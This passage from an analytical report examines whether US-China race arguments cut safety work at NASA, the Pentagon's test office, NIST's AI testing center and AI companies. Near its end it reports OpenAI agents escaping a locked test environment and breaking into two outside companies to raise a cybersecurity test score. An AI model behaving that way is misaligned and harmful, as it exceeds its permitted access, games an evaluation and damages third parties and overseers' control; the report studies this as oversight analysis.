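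The International Space Station suffered the clearest damage. The panel concluded that "significant budget cuts" had pushed it to the "brink of safe operations". The station now has fewer supply flights, spare parts and staff, so a broken component or late cargo ship that was once easy to handle might force American astronauts to come home early. The best explanation for these cuts is that the administration wanted to save money, but it favored exploration while cutting other programs, so the race may have influenced where it made the cuts.

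The effects also reached robotic missions. Employees at NASA's Goddard center in Maryland, which builds and operates science spacecraft, said abrupt moves had left them without vital equipment and colleagues (Eisner, 2026, *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs*). Congress ordered the National Academies to study the center. *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission* (Cartier, 2026) reports that the loss of staff and the rapid consolidation of buildings had compromised Goddard's ability to manage future missions safely. Most of Goddard's work has little to do with beating China to the Moon, so the race is a poor explanation for the cuts there.

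In July 2025, before Duffy's speech, hundreds of current and former NASA staff signed an open letter warning him about safety, called the Voyager Declaration. Among other things, they objected to changing the agency's system of technical authority for any reason other than safety. This system lets engineers and safety officials challenge a decision independently of the project's manager. The signers also warned that a culture of silence was undoing the lessons of the Columbia accident.

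NASA did change the system the following May, when it made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well. NASA said this would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions", according to NASA Watch. But Kshatriya also helps keep Artemis on time. In a September 2026 email to employees, Isaacman said that he, Kshatriya and two colleagues were "putting pressure on the suppliers" to get parts back on schedule. Cowing (2026) published the email as *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*.

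An engineer who objects to a rushed decision may therefore have to persuade someone who is responsible for the schedule. This formally weakens independent oversight, although Kshatriya is not known to have overruled a safety objection to save time. NASA's safety office remains separate, but it had only an acting chief, Nathan Vassberg, from December 2025 until August 2026, when he got the job permanently. NASA justified the reorganization partly by the need for speed but did not say that competition with China required a weaker check on engineering, so any influence of the race is implied at most.

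### The Orion heat shield

The program's best-documented safety decision under schedule pressure concerned the heat shield on the Orion capsule. The shield has to withstand about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit as the capsule returns to Earth. It consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that is supposed to char gradually and carry heat away. After Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in late 2022, engineers found more than 100 places where the charred material had come off unexpectedly.

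NASA's inspector general listed the heat shield among problems that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew" (NASA OIG, 2024). SpaceNews reported the same year that NASA had said little about its investigation and that the only pictures of the shield had come from the inspector general.

In December 2024 NASA announced that the shield had lost material because much of its Avcoat was not porous enough, so gas built up inside and cracked it. More porous parts of the shield had not lost material this way. NASA could have replaced the shield on the next capsule with a more porous one, but it decided to keep the existing shield and change the flight path. Artemis II would descend more steeply and spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking.

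NASA checked this solution with ground tests instead of sending another uncrewed capsule through the atmosphere. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* describes the use of wind tunnels and facilities that reproduce intense heat, among other tests. The inspector general had pointed out that engineers could not reproduce the exact conditions of the first flight, according to Houston Press.

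Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to risk a crew. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had served on the independent review team, also disliked the shield but thought NASA had the problem under control. Isaacman reviewed the decision with both men in January 2026 and kept the plan, though Camarda remained opposed.

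The four astronauts of Artemis II returned safely on April 10, 2026. Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026) reported that inspectors found about nine places where the heat shield had lost charred material. In October NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. The much smaller damage is better evidence for the decision than the safe landing, because it suggests that engineers had correctly identified the cause of the earlier damage. It doesn't show how likely a failure had seemed, or should have seemed, before the flight.

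The choice saved some time, since replacing the shield or flying another test would probably have delayed the crew further. But NASA also gave up time and landing options for safety. The mission slipped from 2024 to 2026, partly because of the shield. With the steeper descent, Orion could travel at most 1,775 nautical miles after entering the atmosphere, down from 4,800, which left fewer places to land if the weather changed. NASA is switching to more porous Avcoat from Artemis III onward.

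China probably added to the pressure. When NASA announced in 2024 that it would keep the shield, its administrator, Bill Nelson, said the revised schedule would still put Americans on the Moon ahead of China. He did not give that as the reason for the decision, so his comment is at most weak evidence that competition with China influenced it. Duffy's remark cannot have caused the decision, because NASA had made it nine months earlier.

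### Adding a test flight

The safety panel had worried for years that NASA was trying too many new things on the first landing. In February 2026 it concluded that Artemis III could not go ahead as planned with "appropriate margins of safety". The crew would have depended on a new lander, new spacesuits and refueling in space, all on a first visit to the lunar south pole. The panel also warned NASA not to let schedule pressure override prudent steps to reduce risk.

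Two days after NASA announced the report, Isaacman turned Artemis III into a practice flight. Astronauts will stay in Earth orbit and try docking with one or both landers, as Apollo 9's crew did before the first Moon landing. NASA had been discussing changes before the report came out, so the report wasn't the only reason for the new plan. The plan removed what NASASpaceflight (2026) called a "high-risk direct jump" to the lunar surface.

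Isaacman presented the extra flight as a way to go faster. "We need to move faster, eliminate delays and achieve our objectives," he said in Bloomberg Government's *NASA Shakes Up Moon Mission With More Tests, Scrapped Upgrade* (2026). He kept the 2028 landing date and canceled a costly rocket upgrade, partly so that NASA could launch more often. More than three years had passed between the first two Artemis flights, and he argued that such gaps were dangerous.

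In October 2026 Isaacman went further, telling an audience at Kennedy Space Center that NASA would not "delude" itself into thinking that more time, more money and fewer flights made its work safer. In the same speech he described "a new space race" and said China could land astronauts within three years (Cowing 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*).

Isaacman rejects the premise that safety slows a program down. He has a point, because crews and engineers learn from flying and lose skills when they wait. But frequent flights help only if NASA studies each one and fixes the problems it finds, which it failed to do with the Shuttle's O-rings before Challenger.

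The safety panel has strongly praised Isaacman, particularly for his decision in February 2026 to classify a 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as a "Type A" mishap, NASA's most serious category. Five thrusters had failed near the space station, and the crew temporarily lost some control of the capsule, but earlier managers had not declared a mishap. Correcting this made it easier to learn from the flight, and Isaacman did so while also promising to beat China.

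On the evidence so far, the race argument has changed how NASA officials talk about safety more than it has reduced safety spending. The measurable cuts were made mainly to save money, and concern about China helped restore funding. Isaacman added a test that NASA's earlier plan had left out. The race may still have kept NASA from delaying further, but no official is on record refusing a particular safety measure because of China.

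The next test is Artemis IV. On October 22, 2026, the safety panel said it would recommend that NASA re-examine the mission, as Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*. Before a lander carries astronauts, NASA requires it to make one uncrewed landing and restart its engine on the surface, but not to take off and return to lunar orbit.

Smith writes that Isaacman wants to land before China and before Trump leaves office in January 2029. If NASA saves time by not adding a takeoff test, the end of Trump's term may be a more important reason than China. Isaacman expects China to take until late 2029, so the United States could land shortly after Trump leaves office and still be first.

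## AI safety and testing in the US government

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the American military to treat AI as a race and to accept some risk from imperfect systems. He had already ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to shrink from 126 civilian positions to 30, which he said was mainly to save money and remove duplication. The Trump administration has asked Congress to more than double the budget of the civilian center that tests frontier AI, citing foreign competition as one reason.

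### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, published its AI strategy on January 9 as a six-page memo from Hegseth to military leaders. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that the military therefore had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

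Hegseth did not define "alignment", and the sentence appears among instructions about learning quickly and measuring how fast systems reach the troops. He may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, in which case the sentence would be much weaker evidence about safety. The technical meaning, which concerns how AI models behave, seems more natural in an AI strategy.

His orders were more specific:

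- Seven "pace-setting projects" must give their first demonstrations within six months. One will develop AI agents to support decisions ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- The military must be able to install the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Officials must treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must let the military use them for any lawful purpose.
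- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and may waive any requirement that isn't in law.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also ordered them to measure how quickly they deployed AI, how much people used it, how it affected missions and whether models were "objective", but he did not ask them to measure errors or accidents.

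The 30-day rule leaves little time for the military's own tests. A company may have tested a model for months before releasing it, but probably not on the military's tasks or networks. But the board can't waive laws, including the federal law that requires realistic testing of major weapons before full production.

Hegseth's memo is stronger evidence that race arguments influence policy than Sean Duffy's remark at NASA that safety could be the enemy of progress, because Hegseth was giving orders. He referred to "adversaries" without naming China, but he clearly gave the race as his reason for accepting more risk. The memo's effect on testing is harder to establish, since he did not name a test to drop and no waiver of a safety test is known to have followed.

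### Cuts to the military's test office

The military was already losing independent testers when Hegseth issued the strategy. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after several weapons performed badly in combat or tests. The armed services still run most of their own tests. The office checks that they design and run each test properly and that the data support their conclusions. It reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the managers who have to deliver a weapon on time.

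Hegseth ordered the cuts on May 27, 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior civilian leaders on leave and gave officials a week to end its contractor support. Between 100 and 200 contractors worked for the office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

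| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Weapons programs under oversight | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Operational test account | $348.7 million in fiscal year 2025 | $336.1 million in 2026, $112.4 million requested for 2027 |

Counts of the earlier staff vary, but all of them imply that the office lost most of its civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had filled 106 of its 126 positions, while reports from 2025 put the staff at about 94.

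According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the request for 2027 would cut the test account by two-thirds in one year, while the Pentagon's total for research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion. The account's share of that total would fall from about $1.60 to 33 cents of every $1,000. The military services have their own test budgets, so total testing may shrink much less than independent oversight does.

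### Why Hegseth cut the office

To justify the cuts, Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder for the military to deploy the best systems quickly, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He did not mention China or any other rival.

Saving money is a plausible explanation because the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the Pentagon's internal review. Senator Warren's office (2026) cited a Pentagon letter acknowledging this when she and other members of Congress asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They complained that by May 2026 the Pentagon had still not provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

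Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the test office, suspected another motive. He and another former official suggested that the administration wanted to field new weapons very quickly, including Golden Dome, a planned defense against foreign missiles. "No testers, no failures," Zacharias told Air & Space Forces Magazine. This motive would connect the cuts to a foreign rival, but neither man was describing a discussion he had witnessed.

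Hegseth made the preference for speed clearer that November, when he announced changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He was arguing that troops face more danger waiting for a weapon than using one that may have faults. That can be true in a war, but it is a less convincing reason to cut the people who find the faults, because a commander needs to know about the faults either way.

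The influence of race arguments on the test office cuts is therefore implied at most. The cuts also came seven months before the AI strategy, so the strategy can't have caused them.

### What the cuts did to testing

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff took on more programs, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, such as electronic warfare. For about two months, they also lost access to a contractor's database of test results. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

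GAO described a risk but did not identify a faulty weapon that oversight had missed. The drop from 265 programs to 173 also overstates the loss of oversight, since some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. In other cases the office decided it no longer needed to oversee a program, and having fewer staff may have encouraged such decisions.

The effect on AI is uncertain but probably unfavorable. One of the two divisions the office closed had handled strategy, policy and emerging technologies. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer under President Joe Biden, said the need for expert testers would grow as weapons came to depend on AI and complex software. The office did protect at least some of the relevant expertise. GAO found that by January 2026 it had rebuilt its cyber unit to nine of its original ten positions.

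The office may also miss new AI systems that the services develop through fast-track programs. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's main fast track. Its staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid tests that the law requires for ordinary programs. GAO did not report how many of the programs involve AI.

Some experienced officials thought the office had grown too large. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called it valuable but "burdensome" and said that scaling it back might make some sense. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. This is a fair point, because much of the office's work concerns whether a weapon is effective, not whether it could cause an accident. DOT&E's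 *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office continued to ensure adequate testing. But by the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, which made that claim harder for outsiders to judge.

Congress disagreed with the cuts and gave the Pentagon's test activities $336 million for 2026, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*. Lawmakers from both parties cited the need to prevent "catastrophic failure" and demanded a report on the cuts within two months. The Pentagon had not delivered the report by May. In April, it had requested the much smaller budget for 2027, although a new law required it to request enough for the office to do its job.

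Cutting testers may not speed up weapons delivery. In December 2025, GAO found that most of the Pentagon's test policies did not reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early. GAO considered these practices essential to delivering weapons when users need them, because testers who join early can find faults while they are still cheap to fix. By August 2026, the Pentagon had carried out none of the report's 13 recommendations, according to Senator Warren's office.

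### New rules on reliable military AI

On June 5, 2026, five months after Hegseth's strategy, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which treated testing more favorably. It directed security agencies to adopt AI faster but also set a standard that the AI had to meet. As Nguyen and Horowitz describe it in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a system must perform its task reliably, cope with unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain under control if it starts to behave differently.

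Agencies can't enforce that standard without testers, so the directive calls for independent evaluation, standard test methods, a dedicated test range, and the staff and computing power to run them. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the directive requires both speed and safeguards instead of trading one for the other. As written, the directive departs from Hegseth's treatment of testing as a blocker.

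It is not yet clear which approach will prevail in practice. The directive came two months after the Pentagon proposed cutting its test account by two-thirds, although money for AI testing could come from other accounts. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, saw more continuity than change in the policy but questioned whether people would trust the administration to carry it out. The directive also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, so a company could lose its contract for refusing uses it considers unsafe.

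Trump's directive replaced one that Biden had signed in October 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented Biden's directive in a speech to the National War College. He warned that the United States had to deploy AI in its security agencies faster than its rivals, or it could "have the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". Sullivan and Hegseth largely agreed on the urgency of the race.

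They disagreed about whether safety slows a program down. Sullivan argued that security and trustworthiness would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down", because people hesitate to use a system they don't trust. He compared AI to the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. He also wanted the government to test the most advanced models before companies released them.

Sullivan offered no evidence from AI, and a railroad is easier to inspect than a language model. His argument also works best for hazards that users can see. If officials don't know that a model is unreliable, they may adopt it just as quickly without testing. Still, his speech shows that a senior official could believe that the US was in an AI race and conclude that the race required more safety work.

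### Money for civilian AI testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main civilian body for testing frontier AI. Under Biden it was called the AI Safety Institute, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

Congress did not cut the center's budget after the name change. For 2026 it again set aside up to $10 million for the center, out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST puts the center's current base at $11 million. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asks for $27 million and 34 new positions.

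| Fiscal year | All NIST work on AI | Positions in that work | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51 million | 81 | No separate figure |
| 2026 | $56 million | 93 | $11 million |
| 2027 request | $73 million | 127 | $27 million |

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026) gives $28 million for the 2027 request, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment as part of the center's increase. Either figure is small by international standards. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million (close to $90 million) a year in 2025, roughly eight times the American center's current budget.

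NIST justified the increase by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The center would spend $11 million of the new money on rapidly testing American and foreign models for capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations. The new staff would include five scientists who specialize in evaluating AI and two experts in offensive cyber operations.

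Although the request cites competition, much of the money would pay for safety work. A test showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon is useful whether or not China is ahead.

The race has changed what the center works on, however. NIST (2026) listed five priorities for it in March: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to use American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them explicitly concerns accidents or a loss of human control, although work on secure deployment could cover both. Spending on safety may therefore grow less than the center's total budget.

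The center's ability to report its findings is also in doubt. NIST promised that the extra money would double the center's evaluation reports in 2027, from four to eight. By November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration has renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

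Reporting to the White House could give the center more influence over companies and other agencies. But it could also make the center's oversight less independent, since the White House sets the policy of staying ahead of China and might not welcome a finding that would delay an American model. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

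### Cuts elsewhere in research

The administration sought more money for AI testing but proposed cuts to most of NIST's other work. Excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress, the agency's budget would fall 28 percent, from $1.18 billion in 2026 to $854 million in 2027. Cybersecurity and privacy research would lose $4.5 million, and biotechnology would lose about a third of its funding.

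NIST explained the biotechnology cut as a way for agencies to meet their legal duties "in the most cost-effective manner possible". The previous year, according to MeriTalk, the administration had tried to cut NIST's budget by $325 million and accused it of funding courses that promoted a "radical climate agenda". Neither explanation involves competition with a rival. The race argument fits these cuts poorly, because the administration describes biotechnology as a field in which the United States is competing for leadership.

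Grants for AI safety research are harder to track because the federal budget doesn't total them separately. The center's proposed increase includes only $829,000 for grants and about $3 million for research contracts, so it would mainly expand the government's own testing rather than university research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding is set to decline in 2027, even as the government has pledged $5 billion for AI as a tool for scientific research. Some of that money could reach safety researchers, but only indirectly.

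### Opposing regulation is different from opposing spending

Officials have used the race argument most openly against regulation. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" as he urged governments not to regulate the AI industry too heavily, but he did not propose cutting a safety budget.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opposed regulation but supported testing. It recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. It also called for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. NIST later cited the plan as its reason for requesting a funding increase for the center.

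State laws have been the main target. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and supporters argued that differing state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

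Blocking a state AI law saves the federal government almost no money, but it can reduce companies' safety spending. A law that requires a company to test a model or publish its safety rules makes the company devote staff and time to that work. The effect of blocking the law depends on what the company would have done anyway. A careful developer might need little extra time to comply, while a careless one might stop testing if the law were blocked.

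Uniform national rules are also a legitimate aim, because fifty sets of requirements could cost a company a lot in legal work without making its models safer. That argument would hold even if China had no AI industry, and it is a reason to replace state rules with good federal ones, not to have no rules.

Trump's statements in November 2026 were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On this view, the race limits safety measures but does not rule them out. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He did not call for less money for testing in either statement.

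### When security concerns delayed AI

Concern about national security has also led the government to slow American companies down. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before their release, but it expressly did not create a licensing requirement. A company that takes part may still lose several weeks of its lead, which the administration might not have asked for if speed were its only goal.

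The government soon went beyond voluntary measures. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these steps as licensing in practice.

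Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so concern about rivals probably helped delay a leading American developer by almost three weeks. This is the opposite of what the race argument predicts. The administration may have had another motive, because it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute, suggests that security was at least part of the reason.

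Such measures protect the public only against the dangers officials look for. A government worried about foreign hackers may test whether a model can break into computer networks but pay less attention to whether it obeys its own users. The government also has to rely on a testing center that had a budget of about $11 million in 2026, although intelligence agencies and the military may help.

### Which budget changes the race explains

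| Change | Reason officials gave | Link to the race argument |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer military test staff and a proposed two-thirds cut to the test account | Savings, redundancy and faster delivery of weapons | Implied at most |
| More money requested for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Dominance over foreign competitors | Stated, but as a reason to spend more |
| Proposed cuts to the rest of NIST | Cost, and in 2026 also opposition to climate education | No evidence |
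| Testing treated as a blocker in the January 2026 strategy | Speed in a military AI race | Stated, but with no known budget change |

The military test account would lose $224 million in 2027, about 14 times what the center would gain from the one increase that officials tied to foreign competition. The two budgets pay for different things, since most of the military money goes to overseeing ordinary weapons such as aircraft and ships. But an administration that wanted to field military AI quickly and safely would have had reason to keep experienced testers in both places.

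The 2027 figures are requests that Congress can change. For 2026, Congress gave both NIST and the Pentagon's test activities more than the administration had requested. The center's increase isn't certain. In June, a House spending bill proposed $725 million for NIST's laboratories, slightly less than the administration had requested, so NIST might have to take money from other research to pay for the new AI tests.

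## Safety commitments and spending at AI companies

In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training for safety reasons, and in November Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company had an agreement that its competitors would stop too. In February, however, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, citing competition as one reason. The competitors in these decisions were mostly other American companies, not Chinese ones.

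### What companies spend and what they disclose

No leading AI company appears to publish a full safety budget, and one would be hard to draw up. A company pays researchers to study how models misbehave and engineers to prevent misuse and theft. It gives them computing power that could otherwise train new models or serve customers, spends time on tests, and sometimes holds back a finished model. Much of this work also helps the business. Preventing theft protects valuable property, and a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Two companies doing the same safety work could therefore report very different budgets, depending on what they counted.

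The figures that companies disclose mostly describe changes rather than totals. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean 10 percent or 40. In November he said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical people from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing news site 千龙网, reports that Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability by late September. The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice.

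In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, inside and outside companies. A transfer of 100 people equals a sixth of that number, although the field has probably grown since then, and some of Anthropic's people are doing security work that the estimate may have left out.

Safety spending is harder to trace. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to medical research and "AI resilience", but did not say how much would go to each. There is no good current figure for how much computing power companies use for safety, and the safety share in Gan's model is an assumption.

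The evidence about testing time is better. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, when they had previously had months. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be true. This is a case of implied influence, because the complaint came from unnamed people and not from whoever set the deadlines. The rivals were other companies.

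### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the most specific promise of safety spending in July 2023, when it said it would spend four years using 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" for a new team called Superalignment. The team's job was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after it was formed, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

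Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the computing power it promised would quickly have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the pledge covered a fifth of a fixed amount. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 2 percent of the 2025 one. This estimate is rough because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

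OpenAI is not known to have cited competition with a rival as its reason for withholding the chips. Leike's remark about products suggests that commercial competition played a part, but a company with no close competitor might also prefer work that earns money to research that doesn't.

### What the safety frameworks allow if a rival goes first

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned against a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it, but this promise did not cover careless rivals.

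In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

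The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, for example if a "rogue state" was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

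The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others pressed ahead, the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

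The people responsible cited rivals as their reason for weakening the promise, so this is stated influence. It is less clear that safety spending fell, because Anthropic was not known to be about to pause when it changed the rule.

In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Google DeepMind's could apply if rivals never adopt similar rules.

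Anthropic wrote its 2023 exception with a hostile government in mind, but the later clauses treat a careless developer in California and one in Beijing alike. The two cases call for different remedies. Congress could require every American company to meet the same standard, which would remove the excuse that a domestic rival is cutting corners. It can't do that to a Chinese company, so American companies could still use competition with China as an excuse.

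OpenAI distinguished commercial competition from competition between countries in *People must remain in control of the future*, which its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026. They wrote that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries compete because they increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

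### The argument that a lead pays for safety

Companies that worry about AI but build it anyway often argue that being ahead allows them to be careful. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A leading company earns more and attracts better staff, so it can afford more safety work.
2. It has the most capable models, and those are the ones whose dangers researchers most need to study.
3. Competitors copy its safety practices because they want the same staff and customers.
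4. If a new model looks dangerous, the company can wait without falling behind.

Amodei emphasizes the third step most, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He says this works to some extent for any company but works better for the leader. He says a "Race to the Top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

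The fourth step matches the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a longer lead lets the leader choose more safety. Anthropic's conduct also gives it some support. The company delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the models' alignment and protect them from theft. No accident had forced the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

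But a company can also use its lead to go faster. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The temptation to keep going grows as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, because a leader that doesn't wait may pull further ahead each month. Constantin notes that only weeks before the delay, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

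Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. No company's lead is long enough to allow the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei has in mind, so the argument supports only modest delays by a single company.

A further problem with the third step is that competitors can copy a leader's exceptions as easily as its safeguards. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with weak protection. A second lowers its own safeguards but stays slightly more careful than the first, and a third cites both to justify doing the same. Each has followed its own rules, but the industry's standard has fallen most of the way to that of its least careful member. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards,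 but that limit drops if the rival lowers its own. OpenAI also requires itself to check that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, which is a stronger protection provided that someone outside the company can examine the judgment.

So far, these clauses have changed what the companies promise, but no company is known to have invoked one to release a model.

### OpenAI's pauses

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Separately, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

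OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research jobs would stay paused until they met tougher security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any development over safety, and noted that its framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold.

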